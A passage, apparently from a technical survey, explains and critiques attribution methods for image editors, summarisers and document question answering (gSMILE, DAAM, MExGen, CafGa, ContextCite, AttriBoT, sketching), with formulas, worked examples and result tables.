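where a₍ₖ₎ and b₍ₖ₎ are the k-th smallest values in each embedding. Suppose a snowy street by day has the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and a clear street at night has (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). Both contain the same three values, so the Wasserstein distance is 0. Comparing them position by position gives an average difference of 0.53. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates and will almost never be exact reorderings of each other, but two very different pictures could still have a similar spread of values.

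The formula in Dehghani and colleagues' paper compares the embeddings position by position. This avoids the problem, but the formula isn't a Wasserstein distance unless the values are sorted first. The samples could also be DINOv2's embeddings of separate patches of the picture. The distance would then depend on what the patches contain and much less on where they are, which might be sensible for an editor that moves objects.

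Dehghani tried cosine distance, which compares embeddings by their direction and depends on the order of the coordinates. With 30 perturbations and the Wasserstein distance for the texts, R² was 0.86 using cosine distance for the pictures and 0.95 using the Wasserstein distance. The higher R² doesn't show that the Wasserstein distance is better, because changing the picture distance changes the target score, and a target that is easier to fit isn't necessarily more informative.

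A more serious problem is that the significance test discards versions with small distances, even though these show which words don't matter. For each version, gSMILE pools the two samples, redraws from the pool 100,000 times, and discards the version if its distance could easily have arisen by chance. If every version with "snowing" looked like the full edit, the filter would remove all of them. None of the remaining versions would contain "snowing", so the surrogate could not estimate its coefficient. The published fidelity figures match a calculation that includes every version, so Dehghani may not have used the filter for them.

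### Which changes count

A distance measures the size of a change but not its direction, like the squared length in the earlier two-word example. Without "snowing", the editor might return a sunny street, and without "weather", it might return a snowy street with different buildings. If the two distances are equal, the evidence for the two words is equal too, even though only removing "snowing" affects whether it snows.

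The distance can only register differences that the embedding captures. DINOv2 represents general visual content, so it is a reasonable choice for a change in the weather. It may be less suitable for another of Dehghani's instructions, "Replace the traffic light with a simple light", where the edit covers a small part of the scene. An alternative is to embed the change itself, as in *EditCLIP Representation Learning for Image Editing* (Wang, 2025). Its method encodes the pictures before and after an edit together, and its scores match human judgments of edits better than earlier measures based on CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text.

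Someone who only cares about snow could use a simpler target score, such as how well each edited picture matches the phrase "a snowy street" according to CLIP. This score has a direction, so a positive coefficient means the word makes the picture snowier. It would miss any other change, but the user would know what it measures.

### When the seed changes the picture

These editors use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it, usually over many steps, guided by the instruction. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, so running the same instruction with a new seed can give different snowflakes, a different sky or even a different car.

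If two edits made with the full instruction but different seeds are 0.3 apart, and dropping "the" also gives a distance of 0.3, the word may have had no effect. Using the same seed for every version removes this noise, but the explanation then applies only to that seed, and another might rank the words differently. Dehghani wanted her consistency test to rule out a heavy dependence on "initialisation factors", but the reported figures don't separate the effect of seeds from the effect of drawing different sets of words. The significance test doesn't help either, because it resamples numbers within two embeddings without using a second seed.

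One remedy is to edit the photograph several times with each version of the instruction. Ten seeds would give ten embeddings for the full instruction and ten for each shortened one. The Wasserstein distance would then compare proper samples. The distance between two groups of embeddings from the full instruction would show how much variation to expect from seeds alone.

This takes more computation. Running the original instruction and 64 shortened ones with ten seeds each requires 650 edits. In Dehghani's timing test, gSMILE took 1,208 seconds for 60 perturbations of InstructPix2Pix, or about 20 seconds each. At that rate, 650 edits would take over three and a half hours. Newer editors make this more practical. *VIBE* (2026) presents one that takes about four seconds per edit on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, so 650 edits would take about 43 minutes.

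Repeated edits are also the only option when a provider doesn't let users set the seed. gSMILE can still run on such systems. *From Machine Learning to Generative AI* (Aslansefat, 2025) links to a notebook that applies gSMILE to image editing with Google's Gemini.

### Linking words to regions with attention

gSMILE gives each word one score for the whole picture. It doesn't show where in the picture the word had its effect. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, addressed this for Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates pictures from text. Their method reads the model's cross-attention, which controls how much each position in the developing picture draws on each word. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023), a study of gender bias that uses DAAM, gives the formula:

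A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d )

Q comes from the picture's internal features, K comes from the words, and d is the dimension of the vectors the model compares. The softmax makes the attention at each position add up to 1 across the words, so a word can lose attention there just because another word gained it.

The model computes these maps in many places (called heads) and at every step. DAAM enlarges them to the same size and averages them:

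map = (1/H) · Σₕ F( (1/T) · Σₜ Mₜ⁽ʰ⁾ )

Here Mₜ⁽ʰ⁾ is the map from head h at step t, H and T are the numbers of heads and steps, and F enlarges each map. This produces one heat map per word, all from a single generation.

Tang and colleagues tested the maps by using them to outline the objects that nouns refer to, and by asking people to rate the maps for all types of word. Both tests mostly measure plausibility. They also found that naming two things from the same category in one prompt made the pictures worse, and that the maps for descriptive adjectives covered too much of the picture. An adjective meant for one object could therefore affect the rest of the scene, which a single score per word would not show.

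Later papers avoid averaging all the attention maps together. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) selects the heads that respond most to the concept instead of weighting all heads equally. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the steps separate, so a user can follow a word's map as the picture forms and see when two words compete for the same area. It rightly describes the maps as a useful attribution signal, not as true outlines of objects.

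All these methods need access to the model's internals, so they don't work on an editor that returns only a picture. They also don't test how the picture would change if a word were removed. A region can draw heavily on "weather" and still look the same without that word, because "snowing" is enough to produce it. Dehghani and colleagues suggest combining attention maps with gSMILE in future work.

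A user can also make a rough map of each word's effect from the edits gSMILE has already made. The user divides every picture into a grid, measures the distance from the reference separately in each cell, and fits one surrogate per cell. This requires the same seed throughout and an editor that keeps the layout fixed, since a street that shifts slightly to the left would register as a change in nearly every cell.

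## Summaries: turning generated text into a score

Testing every way of shortening a seven-word instruction takes only 128 runs. A news article may have 800 words, so a user who wants to know which parts shaped its summary can try only a tiny fraction of the possible perturbations. The summaries are also hard to compare, because two can share few words and still mean the same thing.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built MExGen to deal with both problems. When a language model summarises a document or uses it to answer a question, MExGen scores the parts of the document. In one example, the summary contains the phrase "further skeletal remains" and the word "motorway". MExGen gave high scores to the same phrase in the article and to the motorway's name, "M54". The model seems to have followed the article's wording closely for the phrase and generalised "M54" to "motorway".

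### Comparing two summaries

When token probabilities are available, MExGen re-scores the original summary by averaging the log probabilities of its tokens given the perturbed article. This requires probabilities for the model's whole vocabulary. Some providers return only the most likely tokens, and removing a central sentence from the article may make the summary's original words too unlikely to be included.

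Averaging log probabilities over all tokens gives a single fact little weight. Suppose a summary has 20 tokens, and removing one sentence of the article lowers the log probability of the number "12" by 3 without affecting the other tokens. The average falls by 0.15. Removing another sentence makes a different phrasing more likely and lowers the log probability of ten tokens by 0.5 each, so the average falls by 0.25. The second sentence gets the higher score, although the first supplied the number.

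When only the model's text output is available, the model writes a new summary from each perturbed article, and a scalarizer compares it with the original summary. The simplest scalarizer, embedding similarity, embeds both summaries with a small language model and returns the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings as the score.

BERTScore compares individual tokens. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on its context. Recall, R, takes each token of the original summary, finds the most similar token in the new one and averages these similarities. Precision, P, does the same in the other direction. The score is

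F = 2PR / (P + R)

R falls if the new summary leaves something out, and P falls if it adds something.

BARTScore measures how likely a second language model would be to write the original summary after reading the new one:

(1/ℓ) · Σ log q(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, y′)

Here y is the original summary, ℓ is its length in tokens, y′ is the new summary and q is the second model's probability. This is the formula for the average log probability, with the new summary in place of the article.

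The last option is entailment, which uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Suppose the original summary is "Police have found further remains near a motorway" and the new one is "Police have found remains". The model might assign a probability of 0.98 that the new summary follows from the original, but only 0.10 that the original follows from the new one. MExGen takes the geometric mean, √(0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.31, and converts it to log-odds. The first probability alone wouldn't reflect the lost details. Adding "not" to a summary should also change the entailment score a lot, though it may barely change an embedding.

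Each of these four scalarizers depends on a second model, so any blind spots in that model carry over to the attribution.

### C-LIME and L-SHAP

Leave-one-out works with any of these scores. MExGen also offers two algorithms that remove several units at once, and the number of runs they need grows only in proportion to the number of units. Both remove a unit by deleting it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried having a language model fill the gap with other words, but saw no measurable benefit.

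LIME normally uses thousands of perturbations, however short the input is. It also chooses the number of units to remove at random, so on average about half the article is missing. C-LIME uses five or ten perturbations per unit and removes at most K units at a time, where K is two or three. It then finds the coefficients w that minimise

Σ π(zⱼ) · ( w·zⱼ − S(xⱼ) )²

Here xⱼ is a perturbed article, zⱼ records which units it keeps, and S is the scalarizer. For each number of removed units from 0 to K, the weights π of the articles with that many units removed add up to the same total. An article of 40 sentences has 40 versions with one sentence missing and 780 with two missing, so each version missing one sentence gets 19.5 times as much weight as each version missing two. The experiments did not use LIME's penalty for complicated surrogates, so every unit received a score.

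L-SHAP approximates the Shapley value by removing only units close to the one it is scoring. If N is the set of up to M neighbours on each side of unit s, its score is

φₛ = [ 1 / (K + 1) ] · Σ [ S(x without A) − S(x without A and s) ] / (|N| choose |A|)

The sum is over every set A of at most K neighbours, including the empty set. With M = 2 and K = 2, most units have four neighbours and 11 such sets. Many of the runs are used for several units, so the total is about nine runs per unit.

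Unlike leave-one-out, L-SHAP can give credit to redundant units. Suppose an article consists of two sentences that state the same fact, and either is enough to keep that fact in the summary. Removing one sentence lowers the score by 0 if the other is present and by 1 if the other is missing. L-SHAP averages these two values, so each sentence gets 1/2.

This only works if the two sentences are close together. News articles often state the main point at the top and repeat it much further down, and L-SHAP never removes two distant sentences in the same run. C-LIME can, but rarely does. In a 40-sentence article, a particular pair is one of 780 pairs and appears in one in every 260 triples, so 400 perturbations will remove both sentences together about once. Ordinary LIME would remove both in about a third of its perturbations. C-LIME's limit on removals therefore makes repeated information hard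 to detect.

### From sentences to words

MExGen can use paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words as units. An open-source tool, spaCy, finds the sentences and words. To find phrases, MExGen uses a tree that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. A branch of up to ten words becomes a phrase, and MExGen splits longer branches. It then rejoins small fragments, such as "to" and "the store". Users can exclude punctuation and standard instructions from the attribution.

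The method starts with large units and refines only the most important ones. It first scores the sentences and rescales the results to run from −1 to 1:

ψₛ = 2 · (φₛ − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) − 1

MExGen then splits a sentence if it is among the k highest-scoring sentences and its ψ reaches a cut-off. For DistilBART, a small summarisation model, the researchers used k = 3 and a cut-off of about 1/3, so a sentence's score had to be roughly two thirds of the way from the lowest to the highest. The other sentences stay whole, and MExGen computes new scores for the mixture of whole sentences and smaller parts.

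The table shows the saving for an article of 40 sentences with 20 words each, at ten runs per unit.

| Step | Units | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| All words at once | 800 | 8,000 |
| Sentences only | 40 | 400 |
| Three sentences split into words, 37 kept whole | 97 | 970 |
| Sentences first, then the mixture | 40, then 97 | 1,370 |

Refinement cuts the number of runs to about a sixth. For larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduced the number further by using leave-one-out for the sentences, splitting only the top quarter into phrases, and using as many perturbations as the article has phrases. If each sentence has four phrases, this takes about 200 runs. A surrogate that assumes only a few units matter can also reduce the number of runs.

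Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CafGa* that refinement can miss important words inside units that didn't score highest. Repeated facts make this more likely. If two distant sentences both score near 0 because each can replace the other, MExGen will not split either of them.

### PartitionSHAP and Captum

Two libraries, SHAP and Captum, already offered attribution for generated text. SHAP's tool, PartitionSHAP, arranges the input tokens in a hierarchy, with small groups inside larger ones. According to SHAP's documentation, it works through this hierarchy recursively and returns Owen values. These are a version of the Shapley value that counts only the orders in which the members of a group arrive one after another. For example, four words can arrive in 24 orders, but if they form two pairs, only 8 orders keep both pairs together. With a balanced hierarchy, the exact calculation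 grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of doubling with each extra token.

SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* shows how to apply PartitionSHAP to DistilBART summaries, using the log-odds of the output tokens. If a model returns only text, a text-similarity model approximates the log-odds. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had to read the code to find out how this works, and concluded that it is nearly the same as BARTScore with a summarisation model as the second model.

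Miglani and colleagues designed Captum's interface to leave more of the choices to the user, who can define the units, group them, and specify what replaces them. Replacing "Palm Coast" with another city, for instance, keeps the prompt natural. The target can be the model's own output or any other text, so a user can also study what makes an alternative summary more or less likely. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists five methods: leave-one-out (called "feature ablation"), LIME, Kernel SHAP, exact Shapley values, and sampled Shapley values. The default target score is a log probability. LIME and Kernel SHAP can't produce separate scores for each output token in this interface.

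### The deletion test

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these methods on two collections of news articles, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They ranked units by score per token, so that long units had no advantage, then removed the highest-ranked units until at least 20% of the tokens were gone. Their deletion curve plots the fall in the target score, so a larger area under it is better. PartitionSHAP had at least as many runs as MExGen.

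| Dataset | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
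| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 |

The target score was the average log probability for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, and SHAP's text-based approximation for the other two models. Areas are therefore comparable only within a row.

Dividing an area by 20 gives the average fall in the target score. For DistilBART on XSUM, this is 0.68 for C-LIME and 0.47 for PartitionSHAP. A typical summary token fell to 51% of its original probability with C-LIME's ranking and to 63% with PartitionSHAP's. For Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, those percentages are about 4% and 5%. The answer to a SQuAD question usually depends on a few words in one sentence, and both methods seem to find them.

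The preprint by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, which used only 100 to 200 examples per dataset, had similar results for these two models. C-LIME scored well above PartitionSHAP on XSUM (14.7 to 10.7) but only slightly above it on SQuAD (61.2 to 59.4). Small differences were less stable between versions of the paper. For Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, C-LIME scored higher than PartitionSHAP in the preprint (31.7 to 30.7) but lower in the final version (32.1 to 33.2), which used 500 articles.

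Leave-one-out never performed much worse than C-LIME and L-SHAP, and it needs far fewer runs. With the same refinement, it would need 138 runs for the 40-sentence article instead of 1,370. It is probably the better choice for many users.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also gave Captum's version of LIME the same units and number of runs as C-LIME. They could do this only for DistilBART on XSUM, where C-LIME did clearly better. All the MExGen methods remove a few units at a time, while LIME and PartitionSHAP often remove many, so staying close to the original article seems to help. However, the test favors small removals because it stops after about a fifth of the tokens. The researchers suggest that larger removals may explain why PartitionSHAP sometimes catches up later in the curve.

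A user could also ask the model which parts of the article mattered. To test this, the researchers numbered the units and asked the model to list the most important 30% in order. For Granite-3.3-8B on XSUM, using log probability, the area was 9.5 for the model's own ranking and 18.9 for C-LIME. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail, using BARTScore, it was 13.5 for the model's own ranking and 14.1 for C-LIME. Both models are old, and current ones might do better.

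### Different scores, different rankings

The choice of scalarizer strongly affected which units ranked highest. The table shows the average rank correlation between the attributions from each text-only scalarizer and those from the average log probability. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

| Text-only scalarizer | Summaries (XSUM, DistilBART, C-LIME) | Answers (SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large, L-SHAP) |
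|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| SHAP's text-based score | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Entailment | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The text-only scalarizers correlated much more strongly with one another. On XSUM, their correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, and the highest was between BARTScore and SHAP's score.

Part of the gap probably comes from the difference between re-scoring the original summary and generating a new one. The models in these experiments always chose the most likely next token. Removing a sentence can lower the log probability of the original summary while leaving each of its tokens the most likely choice. The new summary is then identical to the original, and none of the text-only scores change. Once a different token becomes the most likely, the rest of the summary can change abruptly.

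Monteiro Paes and colleagues also ran the deletion test with a different scalarizer from the one used to produce the rankings. Rankings generally did best when the two scalarizers matched, but those based on log probability did well whichever scalarizer the test used. The researchers therefore recommend log probability where it is available. BERTScore was the best substitute. C-LIME with BERTScore could beat PartitionSHAP when the test measured log probability, although only PartitionSHAP had used log probability to compute its scores.

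### Asking practitioners

Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company about how they perceived these explanations. The participants saw XSUM articles with coloured highlights, together with DistilBART's summaries, and compared explanations in pairs. When asked which explained the model's behaviour better, they chose BERTScore in 57% of responses and log probability in 35%, and saw no difference in the rest. They also preferred BERTScore in general, by 64% to 31%.

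The researchers suggest that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss, but they acknowledge that the survey measured perception, not faithfulness. Participants could see whether the highlighted passages resembled the summary, but not what DistilBART would have written without those passages. As with the newsgroup classifier, an explanation could therefore look wrong to them and still be faithful.

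The survey's other comparison is a reason for caution, because perceived faithfulness did not track the deletion test. In that test, for DistilBART on XSUM, L-SHAP had the largest area, at 13.8, and PartitionSHAP had the smallest, at 9.4. Yet participants rated L-SHAP as the least faithful of the three methods they saw. They judged C-LIME significantly better than L-SHAP, even though the two had similar areas in the deletion test, and found no significant difference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP.

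The survey found no significant preference for refined explanations over sentence-level ones, with 56% choosing the refined version. Refinement may matter less to readers than its effect on the deletion curve suggests.

### Letting users choose the units

CafGa, the tool from Boyle and colleagues, lets users define the units themselves. They start with words, sentences or paragraphs, then select any stretch of text and make it a separate unit. In one example, a model decides whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant's only dish is steak tartare, and the customer doesn't eat raw meat. An explanation based on whole sentences highlights the right passages, but it doesn't show whether the model used the fact that the restaurant serves nothing else. The user therefore makes "signature and only dish" a separate unit. This unit gets a high score, and the tool's measure of faithfulness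 rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

CafGa needs only the model's text output. The user sets a rule, such as "the response contains 'no'", and the model answers each perturbed prompt ten times. The share of answers that satisfy the rule is the target score, which Kernel SHAP explains. Ten answers give a rough estimate of the true share, with a typical error of about 16 percentage points if that share is 50%.

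A rule like this could also solve the problem of the number "12" in a 20-token summary. A user could check whether each new summary still contains "12" and get an attribution for that fact that doesn't depend on the phrasing elsewhere. But a summary that says "a dozen" would fail the check, so CafGa also offers rules based on entailment.

Boyle and colleagues asked ten people to create explanations for five kinds of task, including sentiment judgments on Yelp reviews, questions that require several facts, and faulty prompts. Four experts then chose the most helpful of three explanations in ten comparisons each. They preferred the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. None of the tasks was summarisation, and the sample is very small.

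Helpfulness has the same limits as perceived faithfulness. Someone who already suspects a phrase will make it a unit, which could make the explanation more convincing without making it more accurate. CafGa shows deletion and insertion curves to counter this. Boyle and colleagues note that these curves are partly circular, because the explanation and its test both rely on removing text. A user who tries many divisions and keeps the one with the best curve would weaken the check further.

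### Training a surrogate in advance

All the methods so far must query the model again for every new document. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that moves most of these queries to a training stage. It needs only text access and scores how much each sentence of a prompt influences a chosen sentence of the response.

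They first collect 20,000 prompts with the model's responses and turn every sentence into an embedding. They then train a surrogate network to assign each prompt and response an energy, E, which is low when the two fit together. Unlike LIME's surrogate, this one covers many prompts. Training compares a real pair (x, y) with false pairs (x′, y′) and minimises

L = −log [ h(x, y) / ( h(x, y) + Σ h(x′, y′) ) ], where h = exp(−E / 0.1)

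If a real pair has energy 0.1 and a single false pair has energy 0.3, their h values are 0.37 and 0.05. The fraction is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. Lowering the real pair's energy or raising the false pair's energy reduces the loss.

The choice of false pairs determines what the surrogate learns. Some false pairs combine a prompt with an answer by a person or another language model, which teaches the surrogate the target model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of a response to a different prompt, and these teach the surrogate which sentences belong together. Rezaee and colleagues gave the second kind 90% of the weight.

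They tested this choice on 500 examples in which two prompt sentences were on the same topic as a response sentence but only one supported it. A surrogate trained only on style gave the supporting sentence the lower energy 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. Training only on links between sentences raised this to 84%, and training on both raised it to 95%.

A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select the important prompt sentences. It gives each sentence a value m between 0 and 1, and training minimises

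E(selected part, target) − E(remaining part, target) + 0.005 · Σ m

The first term favours selections that fit the target sentence. The second discourages the network from leaving relevant sentences unselected, and the third keeps the selection short.

The interpreter could learn to exploit errors in the surrogate by choosing combinations that wrongly receive low energy. To limit this, after every five passes through the training data, Rezaee and colleagues send the real model prompts containing only the selected sentences and use its responses to update the surrogate.

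After training, an explanation requires no further queries to the target model. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with LIME at 1,000 queries per prompt, which would use as many queries after 20 prompts as their training did (20,000). For prompts of about 15 sentences, this comparison favors their method, because other methods need far fewer queries than LIME does at that setting. C-LIME at ten runs per sentence would need 150 queries per prompt and reach 20,000 after about 133 prompts. Leave-one-out would need 16 per prompt and reach 20,000 after 1,250. In tests of faithfulness, the trained interpreter came close to a text-only version of LIME on one measure but scored well below it on two others.

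The researchers trained one version for answering questions, which accepts at most 20 sentences, and another for writing short biographies from lists of facts, which accepts at most 24, so neither could handle the 40-sentence article.

The method also learns mainly from which sentences tend to occur together. Only the periodic checks show how the model's output changes when a sentence is missing. For example, if a prompt gives a famous person's birthplace and the generated biography repeats it, the interpreter will probably link the two sentences, even when the model had learned the birthplace in training and would have included it anyway.

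## Answers from long documents: attribution with few model calls

Models that answer questions from documents often process far more text than one news article. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of Wikipedia articles from TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset. These articles average 166 sentences, and the longest has 872. Leave-one-out takes 873 runs on the longest article, and each run processes nearly all of it again. If only two or three sentences shaped the answer, almost all of these runs give the same result as the original.

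Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this task context attribution, which means finding the passages that led the model to give its answer. They distinguish it from citation, which means finding passages that support the answer. Suppose the model misreads a sentence and gives a date that no passage supports. There is nothing to cite, but a good attribution would highlight the misread sentence. A passage can also support an answer that the model would have given without it.

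### Removing half the document at a time

ContextCite keeps the model's answer fixed and re-scores it on perturbed documents. Each perturbation keeps or removes every sentence with equal probability, so about half the document is missing. The method converts the answer's probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a linear surrogate could otherwise predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. It then fits the surrogate with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises

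(1/2n) · Σ ( yⱼ − b − w·vⱼ )² + λ · Σ |wᵢ|

Here n is the number of runs, yⱼ is the log-odds in run j, vⱼ records which sentences that run kept, and b is a constant. The weights w are the attribution. The second term penalises every nonzero weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero.

In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite traced the answer mainly to two of those sentences, using 32 runs of the model. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 runs, one for each sentence's weight and one for the constant.

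ContextCite needs fewer model calls because it assumes that few sentences matter. Suppose only one of the 98 sentences matters. Each run shows whether that sentence was in the half that was kept. About half of the other 97 sentences match the first result by chance, and about half of those also match the second. After seven runs, fewer than one unimportant sentence on average still matches every result, and after 12 runs the average is about 0.02. Doubling the length of the document adds only one run. In general, if k of d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k · log d. Real answers take more runs than this idealised case because the other sentences also have small effects.

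With 32 runs for 98 sentences, C-LIME's removals of up to three at a time would test each sentence about once at best.

In another of the paper's examples, the question is which artist has worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Llama-3-70B answered Steven Wilson, with the album *Grace for Drowning*. The answer needs three facts. The album's release date scored 7.96, the sentence linking Wilson to King Crimson 5.17, and the sentence naming the album as his 4.88.

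The same runs can also explain any single sentence of the answer, by scoring that sentence given the text before it. As usual with a generated prefix, this misses indirect effects, so "He is 34 years old" may get no attribution if the sentence before it gives the year of birth.

### Two tests for context attribution

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attributions with two measures that later work has also used. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k highest-scoring units together:

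drop = log p(answer | full document) − log p(answer | document without the top k)

A larger drop means the method found more influential units. Leave-one-out gets the best possible result for k = 1 because it measures this drop for every unit, but other methods can do better for larger k.

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all the scores together. The tester removes random sets of units, predicts the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the units that remain, and compares these predictions with the answer's actual probabilities:

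LDS = rank correlation between Σ (scores of the units kept) and p(answer | units kept)

Suppose three passages score 3, 1 and 0. Keeping the first and second gives a prediction of 4, keeping the first and third gives 3, and keeping the second and third gives 1. If the actual probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05, the LDS is 1, because the predictions are in the right order and the LDS ignores the size of the differences.

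With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both measures. The tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, CNN/Daily Mail and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi. LDS somewhat favours ContextCite because ContextCite's surrogate learns from the same kind of random removals that LDS uses. The log-probability drop doesn't have this bias.

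ContextCite also found more influential sentences than the same regression with Kernel SHAP's weights, especially with few model runs. Those weights favour perturbations that keep almost everything or almost nothing, each of which gives little information about a long document. With words instead of sentences as units, ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower. This may be because an answer can depend on many separate words, and a word's meaning depends heavily on its neighbours.

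Attribution can be used to find prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the injected text first in more than 95% of cases, though two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) kept the leave-one-out score and looked for faster ways to calculate it. Their first technique reuses stored results. Most language models process text from left to right, and the internal results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If passage 80 of 100 is removed, the stored results for the first 79 are still valid. Across all the removals, this should halve the work, but in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times faster. The scores stay the same apart from rounding, but the user needs control over the software that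 runs the model.

A second technique also works from coarse to fine, like MExGen, but discards the unimportant parts of the document. For a document of 100 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, the method removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the two with the largest effects, and then tests their 20 sentences in a document containing only those two paragraphs. The second stage uses a text one fifth as long, so the method takes about as much computation as 14 full runs instead of 100. It relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA the correlation between them was 0.97.

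The third technique is to have a smaller model re-score the large model's answer. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target, leave-one-out scores from a related model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with the target's own scores, compared with 0.88 for a model with 1 billion parameters. The small model can also serve as a filter. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores in the large model.

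The small model needs only the answer's text, so a user could try this when the target is a closed model that returns no probabilities. But Liu and colleagues tested only small models from the same family as the target. An unrelated model might rely on passages that the target did not use, and the attribution would then not explain the target's answer.

Together, these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and attributing an answer could take a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. They were also as accurate as ContextCite with a small fraction of the computation. Accuracy here means agreement with the target model's exact leave-one-out scores, so a method isn't penalized for missing an important passage that leave-one-out also misses.

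### Sketching all the scores at once

These shortcuts come without a general guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, published an algorithm in November 2026 that has one. Instead of removing a passage outright, it can suppress the passage gradually, by scaling down the attention that the model pays to it. Let wᵢ be 0 if passage i is fully present and 1 if it is gone, and let φ(w) be the log probability of the fixed answer. The value without passage i is then a series:

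φ(without i) = φ(full document) + Tᵢ + Tᵢᵢ + Tᵢᵢᵢ + …

Tᵢ is the slope of φ as passage i starts to fade, and the later terms correct for curvature. A single backward pass gives Tᵢ for every passage. The second-order terms are harder to compute because they come from a table T with an entry for every pair of passages. For 1,000 passages the table has a million entries, but leave-one-out needs only the 1,000 on its diagonal.

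The algorithm estimates that diagonal without computing the table. It picks a random number gᵢ for each passage, with an average of 0 and an average square of 1. One differentiated run of the model returns the product Tg, and multiplying its entry i by gᵢ gives

gᵢ · (Tg)ᵢ = Tᵢᵢ · gᵢ² + Σ Tᵢⱼ · gᵢgⱼ

where the sum runs over all other passages j. The products gᵢgⱼ average to zero over many random draws, which leaves Tᵢᵢ. This is a sketch, a random summary of something too large to compute in full. The actual algorithm uses complex numbers, which extend the idea to the higher-order terms, and discards extreme values before averaging. It also estimates how noisy each passage's result is, and it runs ordinary leave-one-out on the noisiest ones.

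The guarantee requires the model to be stable, which means that the terms must shrink quickly:

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1

The left side is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of order r, and α(B) is a bound that should not grow with the document's length. At B = 4, the limit for each order is a quarter of the limit for the previous one, so the algorithm can stop after a few orders. The limit also applies to all the passages together, so only a certain number of them can have very noisy estimates, however long the document is.

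For a stable model, every estimate is within ε · α(4) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of runs is of the order

( √log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε

or one per passage if that is fewer. The length of the document does not appear in the formula. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed δ, no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

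That constant is large, at least in the proof, whose settings require about 14,500 sketches and 360 exact runs for ε = 1/16 and δ = 5%. For a few hundred passages, leave-one-out takes much less computation. The proven saving begins at around 15,000 units, such as the tokens of a long report. Far fewer sketches may be enough in practice, but each takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the method needs gradients.

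The experiment gave Llama-3.2-1B only 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer, the colour that a heated ceramic coating turns. The algorithm evaluated that passage exactly and estimated the effects of the other 11 from eight sketches. The estimates varied less than those from an older kind of sketch, and the terms shrank over the four orders tested, as stability requires. But the important passage stayed in place throughout that stability check, so the check shows only that the model was stable when irrelevant passages faded. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that 12 direct runs might have been faster.

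### When two passages say the same thing

Search results often repeat one another. If either of two passages is enough to answer the question, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, as with "great" and "superb" in the film review. A user who deleted every passage with a score of zero would lose the answer. Faster versions of leave-one-out have the same flaw. Coarse-to-fine search may discard both passages at the first step. In the sketching algorithm, the joint effect of the two passages is the off-diagonal entry Tᵢⱼ, which the averaging treats as noise.

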